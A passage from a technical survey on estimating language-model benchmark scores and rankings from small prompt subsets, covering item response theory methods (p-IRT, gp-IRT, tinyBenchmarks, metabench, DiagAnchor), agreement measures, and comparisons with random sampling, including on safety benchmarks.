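The result is close to the true score because the predictions in the table are accurate on average, even though they can be far off for individual prompts. A prediction of 0.52 is wrong by about half a point on each answer, but the errors mostly cancel over 253 prompts. Psychometricians call the curve that links ability to the expected pass rate the test characteristic curve. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes p-IRT as a weighted combination of the observed pass rate and this curve for the unseen prompts.

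### How much p-IRT can gain

Suppose the Rasch model holds exactly. The average of P(1 − P) over the benchmark is then 0.117, which is also how much the full score rises for each unit of ability. If the 100 prompts have the same mix as the benchmark, their total Fisher information is 11.7, and the standard error of the ability is 1/√11.7, or 0.29. The standard error of the p-IRT estimate is about 0.29 × 0.117, or 3.4 points. Proportional stratified sampling by difficulty gave the same figure, so p-IRT is no more precise than that method on a representative set.

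Estimating ability works better than taking the plain mean when the set is informative instead of representative. With 100 medium prompts, the information rises to 25 and the standard error of the ability falls to 0.2. The estimated score then has a standard error of 2.3 points, while the plain mean of the same answers would be 14.5 points too low.

This precision depends on predictions for prompts quite unlike the ones in the set. If the new model makes careless mistakes and passes 85% of the easy prompts instead of the predicted 95%, the estimate is five points too high, and the model's answers to medium prompts would not reveal the error.

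### A mixture that guards against a wrong latent-trait model

Maia Polo and colleagues protect against such errors by averaging the two estimates. They call the result generalized p-IRT, or gp-IRT:

gp-IRT = λ × weighted mean + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

The weighted mean is roughly right on average but noisy. The p-IRT estimate is steadier but may be consistently wrong. If the weighted mean has variance v and no bias, and p-IRT has bias b and no variance, the expected squared error of the mixture is λ²v + (1 − λ)²b². This is smallest when

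λ = b² / (v + b²)

To estimate b, they split the existing models into two groups and fit the latent-trait model to one of them. They then give the fitted model half of the other group's answers, use it to predict the rest, and average the gap between predicted and actual scores. To estimate v, they divide the average variance of the existing models' answers by the number of prompts in the set. By default, they divide by a further 4 if they picked the prompts by clustering, because they expect such sets to have lower variance.

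Suppose the average variance is 0.2 and b is 2 points. Then v = 0.2 / 400 = 0.0005, λ is 0.44, and the estimate in the example is 66.0%. If b were 5 points, λ would be 0.83 and the estimate would be 66.7%, much closer to the weighted mean. A larger set also shifts weight to the actual answers. With 400 prompts and b at 2 points, λ is 0.76.

The protection has two gaps. First, b is estimated from existing models, so a new model with very unusual strengths gets the same λ as a typical one. Second, the formula treats the variance of p-IRT as zero. That is reasonable when the ability estimate rests on thousands of answers, as in the procedure for estimating b. But with a single set of 100 prompts, the standard error is 2 to 3 points by the calculation above, even if the Rasch model is exactly right, so gp-IRT probably gives p-IRT too much weight.

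She and Lin tested both estimates with each of their methods for choosing questions from a 519-question agent benchmark. The table gives the average error in points.

| How they chose the questions | 50 questions, weighted mean | 50 questions, gp-IRT | 100 questions, weighted mean | 100 questions, gp-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands of difficulty | 3.37 | 3.28 | 2.71 | 2.65 |
| Clusters with similar past results | 3.44 | 2.77 | 2.93 | 2.46 |
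| Clusters with similar fitted parameters | 7.95 | 5.47 | 4.21 | 2.88 |

Random questions with a plain mean had errors of 4.41 and 2.94. Changing the recovery rule barely affected the error for the difficulty bands, as the Rasch calculation would suggest, but it greatly reduced the error for the worst set, at least at 100 questions. With only ten questions chosen from clusters of past results, changing the rule to gp-IRT raised the error from 6.2 to 10.1 points.

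### tinyBenchmarks

Later papers copied or disputed the combination of a clustered set and gp-IRT. Maia Polo and colleagues started with the public results of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which then had about 29,000 prompts across six tests, including MMLU, a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They also used results from 30 models on HELM Lite, a collection of ten tests, and from 100 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers to 805 requests.

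Their latent-trait model is a 2PL with several abilities:

P = σ(α·θ − β)

Here θ and α are lists of abilities and weights, as in MetaEval, and β sets how hard the prompt is. The number of abilities is whichever of 2, 5, 10 and 15 best predicted held-out answers. Each prompt's fitted α and β define a point with at most 16 coordinates. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the points into as many clusters as there are prompts in the small set. The prompt nearest the centre of each cluster enters the set, and its weight is the cluster's share of the benchmark. Prompts in one cluster should be about equally hard and need similar abilities, so one of them can represent the others.

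For the leaderboard and AlpacaEval, Maia Polo and colleagues held out a quarter of the models, either at random or by taking the newest, and predicted their full scores. With 100 prompts per test, the best methods had an average error of about 2 points or less on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, where those 100 prompts replaced 14,000, the error was within 4 points for all but one of 99 held-out models, and the exception had an extremely low score. For the leaderboard as a whole, 180 prompts, 30 per test, were enough.

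Stratified random sampling needed more than 400 MMLU questions to do as well. A rough calculation gives a similar result. For a model that passes 65% of the questions, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by 3.8 points on average, and one from 400 would be off by 1.9. The method therefore needed about a quarter as many questions as random sampling.

They also collected 40 models specialised for fields such as code, biology or finance, which might well pass and fail in unfamiliar patterns. On these models, the error rose only slightly for sets built from fitted parameters, but much more for sets built by clustering the raw passes and fails. Maia Polo and colleagues still expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but pass complicated ones, and recommend refitting the parameters and updating the set from time to time.

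The 100 questions published as tinyMMLU came from the random seed with the lowest error on the held-out models. The average results do not depend on this choice, but the published set's error on those models is probably a little lower than it would be on new models.

### What later work changed

tinyBenchmarks needs answers that are either right or wrong. Where a benchmark gives partial credit, Maia Polo and colleagues choose a cutoff that turns scores into passes and fails while keeping the total about the same. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed the cutoff. They assume that the log-odds of a score between 0 and 1 follow a bell curve around aθ − b, where θ is the model's ability. They also split each ability into a general part and an adjustment for each benchmark or metric, so that results on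 one can improve the estimate on another. With 70 models and five benchmarks, they report stable ability estimates from 3% of the prompts, and errors up to 10% lower from the shared structure.

The saving over random sampling has held up less well. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested tinyBenchmarks on 70 benchmarks, with sets from 2% to 50% of the prompts. On the 44 text benchmarks, its average error was 3.65 points, versus 3.47 for random prompts. On the ten agent benchmarks, its average error was 6.27 points, versus 6.14 for random prompts. Evaluators should therefore not expect the large gain seen on MMLU on a typical benchmark.

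Another criticism is that the latent-trait model's fit may be unreliable. With 15 abilities, it has 16 numbers to estimate for each prompt, but three quarters of 395 language models supply only about 296 answers. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) raised this doubt in *metabench* and also argued that clusters of parameters may cover the range of abilities badly. They used far more language models and a much simpler latent-trait model.

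### metabench

Kipnis and colleagues collected the answers of 6,875 models from the same leaderboard, of which 5,055 had run all six tests. After removing prompts that nearly every model passed, or that had almost no correlation with the total score, they built the set in four steps:

1. For each test, draw many random subsets of 350 prompts and keep the one that best predicts the full score of models outside the fit.
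2. Fit a latent-trait model with one ability to those 350 prompts.
3. Divide the range of abilities into bands that hold equal shares of the models.
4. In each band, take the prompt with the highest Fisher information, provided it is above a threshold, and never take the same prompt twice.

They chose the type of latent-trait model, the method of estimating ability and the threshold with a penalty on the number of prompts, so extra prompts were worth including only if they improved accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. The resulting set has 858 prompts, about 3% of the original 28,632. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, contributed the most at 237, and HellaSwag, the sentence completion test, the fewest at 93.

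Picking prompts by ability band keeps the set from crowding around the average model, but the set is still informative rather than representative, so a model's pass rate on it must be corrected to recover its full score. Kipnis and colleagues did this with a generalized additive model, a smooth curve that predicts a language model's full score from its ability and its pass rate on the set, without predicting its answer to each unseen prompt. They fitted the curve to existing models, whose full scores they knew.

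The regression in metabench needs fitted curves only for the prompts it might use, while p-IRT needs a good fitted curve for every prompt in the benchmark. But the regression also needs many existing models with full scores, and it assumes that the relation between ability and score will be the same for new models.

The rule was tested on a tenth of the models, which had been held out of the fit. The test used root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more than the average error does.

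| Test | Prompts kept | Error using that test's answers | Error using answers from all six tests | Error of the best random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 145 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| GSM8K | 237 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| HellaSwag | 93 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| MMLU | 96 | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 154 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| WinoGrande | 133 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.89 |
| Average | | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.74 |

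The last column shows the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size, with the same kind of fitted curve, so it is a hard comparison. Choosing prompts by Fisher information did better on five tests and worse on GSM8K. The recovery step gave the larger improvement, from 1.60 to 1.24. Scores on the six tests correlate with one another (0.57 to 0.96), so a model's answers on one test help predict its scores on the others. For the average over all six tests, the error was 0.58 points and the rank correlation with the true order was 0.998.

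Kipnis and colleagues say that they halved the error of tinyBenchmarks, with an average error of 0.97 points on MMLU. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had about 13 times as many models to learn from and their joint estimates use answers to all 858 prompts. Their held-out models were also a random tenth of the same leaderboard population, in which many models are fine-tuned versions of others. They compare the extreme case to testing several batches of clones. The error would probably be larger for a model not closely related to any in the pool.

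A small public set is also easy to train on, and the recovery rule would carry any false gain over to the full-benchmark estimate. Kipnis and colleagues made a second version of metabench with different prompts and fine-tuned three Llama models on the first. Scores rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points on the version used for training, but by only 0.4 to 3.3 points on the other. A clear gap between a model's scores on the two versions may therefore mean that it was trained on one of them.

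### Why ability and pass rate disagree

metabench and p-IRT both convert ability back into a pass rate. Some evaluators stop earlier and rank models by ability itself, which can give a different order. Under the 2PL, the best-fitting ability is the θ that satisfies

Σ aᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

where xᵢ is the answer to prompt i and aᵢ its discrimination, so the left side is the weighted total of passes. Two models with the same pass rate therefore get different abilities if one of them passes more of the sharp prompts.

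Suppose a test has 50 sharp prompts with discrimination a = 2 and 50 blunt ones with a = 0.5, all of difficulty 0. Model X passes 40 sharp and 25 blunt prompts, and model Y passes 30 sharp and 35 blunt ones, so both score 65%. Weighting each pass by a gives totals of 92.5 for X and 77.5 for Y, which correspond to abilities of 0.63 and 0.29. The gap in ability is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck.

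The disagreement also affects the estimated score. If the test is a reduced set from a large benchmark with the same mix of prompts, the 2PL predicts that X will pass 68% of the remaining prompts and Y 59%, though both passed 65% of the reduced set. If the models' different results on sharp and blunt prompts are real and persist across the benchmark, p-IRT will be about 3 points too high for X and 6 points too low for Y. The weighted mean in gp-IRT moves both estimates back towards 65%.

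*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* shows the pattern in real data. On MMLU's high school government and politics questions, models with similar averages fell into separate curved bands when plotted against ability, and one band was mostly models derived from Mistral. Weighting each question by its discrimination merged the bands almost completely. The merging follows from the equation above, so it is not evidence that the weighted average is a better measure. The separate bands show that families of models differ in which questions they get right.

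How much the ranking of models changes when ability replaces accuracy depends on the benchmark. On safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 to 1.00 between ability and the plain safety score. They value ability because it separates models that all score near the top. For example, two models that score 0.957 and 0.999 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark differ by nearly five units of ability. Much of that gap arises because the logistic curve stretches the scale near 100%, where a model's position depends on a handful of failures. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the two rankings agree less when discrimination varies more between prompts. On MATH, two Qwen models with 72 billion parameters ranked much higher by ability than by accuracy, while smaller distilled Qwen models kept the same ranks.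 In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that such differences reflect different theories of capability rather than errors in either number. Averaging treats all questions as equally informative and defines capability as the expected pass rate on questions of that kind. A latent-trait model defines it as a parameter in a formula that someone chose. Evaluators who use a latent-trait model only to save prompts may adopt its theory of capability without noticing.

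To show the effect, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks. The order of the models was mostly the same under both theories, but one Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks and a lower ability on the one with easier questions. Jo and Wilson don't claim that either theory is correct. They ask evaluators to state which theory they use and to check whether their conclusions hold under a different one.

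Others reply that unequal weights are the purpose of the method. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* treats the lower weight on easy prompts as a benefit, because a pass that almost any model could achieve is little evidence of which model is better. This argument is convincing when low discrimination comes from noisy answers, but less convincing when the prompt tests a skill that few other prompts share, because the weights then favour whichever skill has the most prompts.

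The weights also depend on the models used to fit them. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions in MMLU had a fitted discrimination of zero, so nearly half of the questions that count toward a model's accuracy in that subject had no influence on its estimated ability. The subject was hard for the models in the pool, most of which were open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A stronger pool would probably give many of these questions a positive discrimination, and the same answers would then produce a different ability estimate.

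## How well do small sets reproduce full-benchmark rankings?

A subset with a few percent of the prompts usually ranks a varied pool of models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.9 or more. It does much worse at ordering models whose full scores lie within a few points of each other, and at identifying a model's weak subjects. Published papers mostly report the rank correlation, which can be 0.97 even when the order of the top five models is reversed.

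### Measures of agreement

Suppose an evaluator has estimated the scores of M models from a reduced set and also knows their full scores. The error for each model is the estimate minus the full score. Researchers use several measures of agreement:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error.
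- Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (M(M² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.
- Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs.
- Pairwise accuracy at a margin is the share of pairs in the correct order, counting only pairs whose full scores differ by at least the margin.

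Bowyer and colleagues also define Pearson's r, the linear correlation between estimated and full scores. Adding a constant to every estimated score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change r, so a set that halves every gap between models still gets a perfect r of 1.

In a hypothetical comparison of 20 models, the best five score 88, 87, 86, 85 and 84 on the full benchmark, and the other 15 score in steps of 4 from 80 down to 24. A reduced set gives the 15 weaker models the same scores as the full benchmark but gives the top five 84, 85, 86, 87 and 88, which reverses their order.

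| Measure | All 20 models | Top five only |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| RMSE | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Spearman's rho | 0.97 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.89 | −1 |
| Pairs in the right order, any gap | 95% | 0% |
| Pairs in the right order, gap of 2 or more | 97% | 0% |
| Pairs in the right order, gap of 5 or more | 100% | no such pairs |

Rho is high because 180 of the 190 pairs include at least one of the weaker models, and those pairs are easy to order. Adding more weak models to the pool would raise rho further, even if the reduced set stayed the same. Rho values are therefore comparable only if they come from pools with a similar spread of ability.

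Small pools of test models also make a high rho easier to reach. Spagliardi and colleagues report that adaptive testing kept rho above 0.90 on their safety benchmarks with at least 80% fewer prompts wherever that level was attainable, and with up to 99.9% fewer on AIR-Bench 2024. They averaged over 70 to 100 random splits, each with ten held-out models. With ten models, rho would still be 0.94 if the small set's ranking swapped the first model with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, which would put every model in the wrong place.

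Ling and colleagues found an average rho of 0.93 with 20% of the prompts and 0.97 with 50%, across 70 benchmarks and four ways of building the set, including random selection. Because the rankings changed so little, they used MAE as their main measure.

### Models that are close together

Whether a reduced set keeps two models in order depends on how their errors compare with the gap between them. If model A is d points ahead of model B on the full benchmark, the estimated gap is

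d + e_A − e_B

where e_A and e_B are the two errors. *HoloCosm* (2026) derives from this that the order is safe whenever the sizes of the two errors add up to less than d. A small average error over all models does not ensure this for a pair that is half a point apart. *HoloCosm* therefore recommends measuring the gaps between pairs directly, and its own measure of ranking risk penalises a gap that shrinks as well as one that changes sign.

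Suppose each model's estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, as in the stratified example with 100 prompts, and the errors are independent. The difference between two models' estimates then has a standard error of 3.2 × √2, or 4.5 points. A model that is truly 2 points better would score lower about a third of the time, and the measured gap would have to be about 9 points to pass the usual 5% significance test.

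The errors are independent only if the evaluator draws separate prompts for each model. When both models answer the same prompts, an unusually hard draw lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When answers are scored pass or fail, prompts that both models pass or both fail add nothing to the difference between their scores. The variance of the per-prompt difference is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, minus the square of the difference in scores. The table compares designs for two models that score 64.5% and 62.5% on a very large benchmark, using simple random samples of its prompts.

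| Design | Standard error of the difference, 100 prompts | Chance of the wrong order | Prompts needed to resolve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for each model | 6.8 points | 38% | about 4,450 per model |
| Same prompts, models disagree on 23% | 4.8 points | 34% | about 2,200 |
| Same prompts, models disagree on 10% | 3.2 points | 26% | about 960 |

The middle row is typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a prompt is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance for a single model with pass rate p. Testing both models on the same prompts therefore about halves the number of prompts each must answer, and the saving is larger when the models are closely related, such as two checkpoints from one training run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024)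 calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra answers. But even for closely related models, 100 prompts are far too few to detect a 2-point gap.

Wang also recommends averaging several answers to each prompt, which reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to pass a significance test on separate prompts and by 8 points on shared ones. Averaging many answers to the shared prompts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. This advice suits evaluators who already run the full benchmark. For a random subset, it is better to use the extra runs on new prompts, which reduce both the noise in the answers and the noise from the choice of prompts.

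Comparing many models at once is another source of error. Among 20 equally good models there are 190 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level should produce nine or ten false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Claims that one model was better than another held up only after the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

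The full benchmark has limited precision too. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a test of 899 questions from many disciplines, on which gaps below about 2 points are too small to distinguish from chance. Its developers drew half of the questions 1,000 times, keeping the mix of disciplines, and reranked the top ten models each time. The average Kendall correlation with the ranking on all 899 questions was 0.89, so two or three of the 45 model pairs changed order on average. The leading model stayed first in 94% of the draws. With 90% of the questions, the correlation rose only to 0.97. When a reduced set fails to reproduce the order of two models half a point apart, the order on the full benchmark may itself be due to chance.

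Pairwise accuracy at a margin avoids this problem by ignoring pairs of models whose scores are too close. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) use it to check a method that predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of these scores, predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, and compared the predicted and true order of every pair of models with at least one hidden score.

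| Smallest true gap counted | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |

About one pair in twelve was still in the wrong order when the true gap was at least 5 points. The percentages are medians over benchmarks, but if they held for all the pairs together, the method would have correctly ordered only about 56% of pairs less than 5 points apart, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The method uses whole-benchmark scores and selects no prompts, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of reduced sets, but a set with errors of 4 or 5 points should be similarly unreliable on close pairs.

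### What a fair test requires

The models used to test a small set must not have influenced the prompt scores, the prompt selection or the recovery rule. Otherwise the measured agreement with the full benchmark is likely to be too high, as the correlation of 0.97 for the public part of *Humanity's First Exam* may be. An evaluator who tries several set sizes or fitting methods and reports the one that did best on the held-out models has used those models to make that choice.

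A single split of the models can give good results by chance, so researchers repeat the split many times and average the results. But random splits usually leave close relatives of the test models among the existing models, as in the test of metabench. This makes the test models' scores easier to predict than those of a model from a new developer.

A correlation should also be compared with a baseline for question sets of the same size. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares rankings from retrieved questions with rankings from a task's own test set. It also measures how well a random subset of the test set, with the same number of questions, reproduces the full set's ranking, which shows how much disagreement comes from size alone. A rho of 0.9 means little unless random sets of that size reach a clearly lower value, such as 0.7.

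The usual target, the full-benchmark score, raises a less obvious problem. It includes the answers on the reduced set, so those answers count both in the estimate and in the score that the estimate should match. A method that runs every prompt reaches zero error automatically. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, argue for comparing the estimate with prompts outside the set instead. Let q be the estimate and θ the model's underlying chance of passing a prompt of this kind. If the reduced set has n of the benchmark's N prompts, the expected squared errors are

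against the unseen prompts: E[(q − θ)²] + Var(mean of unseen answers)

against the full benchmark: E[(q − θ)²] + Var(mean of all answers) − 2(n/N) Cov(q, mean of observed answers)

The covariance in the second formula depends on the method, so it can make one method look better than another even when both estimate θ equally well. The first formula has no such term. If θ is 64.5%, the benchmark has 1,000 prompts and the estimate is the pass rate on a random set, the RMSE in percentage points is as follows.

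| Prompts run | Against θ | Against the full benchmark | Against the unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 900 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

With 100 prompts, the error is about the same against the full benchmark as against θ, but with 500 it is well below the error against θ. The error in the last column rises again at 900 because only 100 unseen prompts remain, and their average is noisy. Krumdick and colleagues therefore set aside a fixed 128 prompts per task that no method may run. This keeps the noise the same for every method, but the noise adds to every reported error. In this example, even a perfect estimate of θ would miss the pass rate on 128 prompts by 3.4 points on average. Their best methods missed by 5.4 points after 16 prompts and by 3.4 points after 128, so much of the second figure is probably noise in the target.

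The right target depends on the purpose. The full-benchmark score is appropriate for reproducing a published leaderboard score, because the evaluator already knows part of the answer after running the reduced set. Scores on the unseen prompts are fairer for estimating a model's ability, or for comparing methods that spread their prompts differently over several benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues use the unseen prompts because they want to estimate ability. In their hardest test, they predicted a new model's scores on 112 tasks from which it had answered no prompts. After 16 adaptively chosen prompts from other tasks, the predictions were off by less than 7 points on average.

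### Short tests for eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of this kind, using 192 models that range from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They tested the models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. The other three contain harmless requests that look harmful, health questions, and questions that test truthfulness. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature zero.

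They first fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark and looked for patterns in the resulting abilities. Three broader abilities explained 77% of the variation between models:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third benchmark of harmful requests, plus OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmark of harmless requests, with its direction reversed.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
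- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and the health questions.

To test the reduced sets, they split the models at random 20 times, with 75% for calibration and 25% for testing. They used only the calibration models to fit the 2PL, select the prompts and fit a smooth curve that converts the short-test result into a full score. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets at each size. These had the same number of prompts from each benchmark as the selected sets and used the same kind of curve, so any difference came from the choice of prompts.

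They built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each of the three abilities. The 75 prompts are less than 2% of the collection.

| Ability | RMSE, selected prompts | RMSE, random prompts | Rho, selected prompts | Rho, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

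The errors are probably on a scale where a perfect score is 1, so 0.047 would be 4.7 points. In an online summary, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe them as about 5% of a standard deviation, but errors that small relative to the spread of the models' scores would give a rho above 0.99.

The truthfulness test has the smallest error but the worst ranking. A rough calculation from the two measures suggests that the models' truthfulness scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with about 14 for refusal strictness. A 4-point error affects the ranking much more when scores are so close together. Selecting prompts clearly helps with refusal strictness and the truthfulness ranking, but makes almost no difference for contextual harm.

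Splitting the prompts by ability also helped. When the researchers put the same number of prompts into a single test for all eight benchmarks, the rho for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

With adaptive testing, about ten prompts per benchmark were enough to recover the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with a rho of 0.92 to 0.94. That is 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks use. The errors in the scores were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random prompts, but this advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 prompts. With 50, random prompts estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

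For a single score that combines all eight benchmarks, adaptive testing stayed ahead of random selection for longer. With 25 prompts, its error was 22% lower, and random selection needed about 55 prompts to match it. Its ranking had a rho of 0.92, which random selection reached with 75 to 100 prompts. The fixed test beat random selection with 10 to 50 prompts but fell behind with more.

These results for the combined score depend on reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging. In a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction and partly cancels out the other two, so the combined scores bunch together and are hard to rank. With 25 adaptively chosen prompts, rho was 0.79 for the plain average and 0.96 after the reversal. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the reversal raised the rho of 25 random prompts from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger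 gain than any of the tested selection methods achieved over random prompts. Across seven ways of combining benchmarks, rankings were nearly always easier to recover when the combined benchmarks agreed in direction.

The design meets most requirements for a fair test. The full scores include the observed prompts, but ten out of several hundred make little difference. The main reservation is that the splits were random, so most test models would have had close relatives in the calibration group, as the pool has 36 models from Alibaba, mostly Qwen, and 19 from Mistral. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that future models will need their own calibration, and that reproducing a benchmark with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

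### What a correct ranking leaves out

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-prompt test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The other 41 pairs had nearly equal abilities on all eight. Models with the same score can still fail on very different prompts, and the two models in each of these pairs gave different results on a median of 1,052 prompts.

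Developers often want this kind of detail because it shows them which training data to add, but a reduced set can rank models correctly without providing it. In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reduced sets provide this detail, using eight multilingual benchmarks with 571 to 39,105 prompts and about 40 models each. An automatic tagger sorted the prompts into up to 35 groups by the capability they require. For each held-out model, they checked whether the reduced set ranked the groups correctly by performance and how many of the model's three weakest groups it identified. The table shows the results with 10% of the prompts, averaged over the benchmarks.

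| Method | Rho between models | MAE, points | Rho between groups | Weakest three groups found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 0.94 | 1.25 | undefined | 41% |
| Random prompts within each group | 0.93 | 1.58 | 0.78 | 57% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.71 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor | 0.94 | 1.72 | 0.90 | 72% |

The random sets ranked the models almost as well as any other method but missed more than half of the weakest groups. Some groups got no prompts, which is why one entry is undefined, and others got too few for a reliable score. One benchmark has 9,117 prompts in 35 groups, so a 10% sample contains about 26 prompts per group on average. For a model that passes about two thirds of them, the standard error of a group's score is about 9 percentage points, which is often more than the difference between one group and the next.

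DiagAnchor, the method that Liu, Liu and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Give every group at least one prompt if the budget allows, and divide the rest in proportion to the square root of each group's size. Small groups then get more than their proportional share.
2. Within each group, cluster the prompts by how the existing models scored on them, and choose the prompt nearest the centre of each cluster.
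3. Run the new model on the chosen prompts, and weight the existing models by how closely their answers match the new model's.
4. Predict each unseen prompt from the weighted average of the existing models, then correct it by the error of the same prediction on the most similar chosen prompt.

If the weighted average predicts 0.7 on a chosen prompt and the new model fails it, the error is −0.7. Adding that error to the weighted average of 0.8 on a similar unseen prompt gives a prediction of 0.1.

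With 5% of the prompts, dividing them equally among the groups found 70% of the weakest groups, compared with 62% when they were divided in proportion to group size. But equal division also raised the average error in the overall score from 1.86 to 2.19 points and lowered the rho between models from 0.93 to 0.90. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the set is for ranking models or for finding their weaknesses before dividing up the prompts.

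DiagAnchor helped less with languages, which it did not use when allocating prompts. With 10% of the prompts, it found 64% of each model's three weakest languages, compared with 61% for tinyBenchmarks and 52% for random prompts. An evaluator who needs conclusions about languages should probably group the prompts by language before allocating them.

The full-benchmark results used as the reference are uncertain. The tagger agreed with human labels on 87.5% of the prompts checked, and groups with few prompts may rank among the weakest only by chance. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance. When the existing models were all older than the ten new ones, DiagAnchor still led in finding weak groups, but its lead shrank to 1.8 percentage points with 5% of the prompts and 4.8 points with 10%.

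With 1% of the prompts, DiagAnchor found 60% of the weakest groups, slightly fewer than an older method that also predicts unseen answers from existing models. Without these predictions, using only the new model's answers to the same prompts, it found 39%. Much of its success at this size therefore comes from weaknesses that existing models share, so it could easily miss a weakness that only the new model has.

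## Do carefully chosen prompts beat random ones?

Carefully chosen prompts often estimate a model's full score better than the same number of random ones, but the advantage is usually modest and depends heavily on the method used to estimate the full score from the subset. In some recent tests, random prompts did better than the selected ones.

### Why random sampling is hard to beat

Random sampling needs no earlier results, so an evaluator can use it on a benchmark that no model has attempted. It also has no fitted parameters that could be wrong or go out of date. For a new model with pass rate p and a set of n random prompts, the standard error is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the evaluator knows the worst case in advance. On a very large benchmark, this worst case is 7.1 percentage points with 50 prompts, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400. An evaluator can't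 calculate the error of a set of top-scoring prompts this way, because it also depends on how well the latent-trait model fits.

Random sets also rank a varied pool well. Suppose the models' full scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and all the models answer the same 100 random prompts. The error that affects the order is then about 3.4 points per model, because testing on shared prompts typically halves the variance of the difference between two models. If scores and errors both follow bell curves, the share of pairs in the right order is

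1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between true and estimated scores. Here r is 15 / √(15² + 3.4²) = 0.975, and the share is 93%. A better choice of prompts can only correct the other 7%, so a pool like this one can hardly show which selection method is best. If the standard deviation were 5 points, r would be 0.83 and random prompts would order only 81% of the pairs correctly.

### Regression on random prompts

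Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating full scores on 19 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they had results from at least 84 models and treated a random 75% of these as existing models and the rest as new ones. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

One method draws the prompts at random and then fits a ridge regression, which predicts the full score from the answers on the set:

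score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

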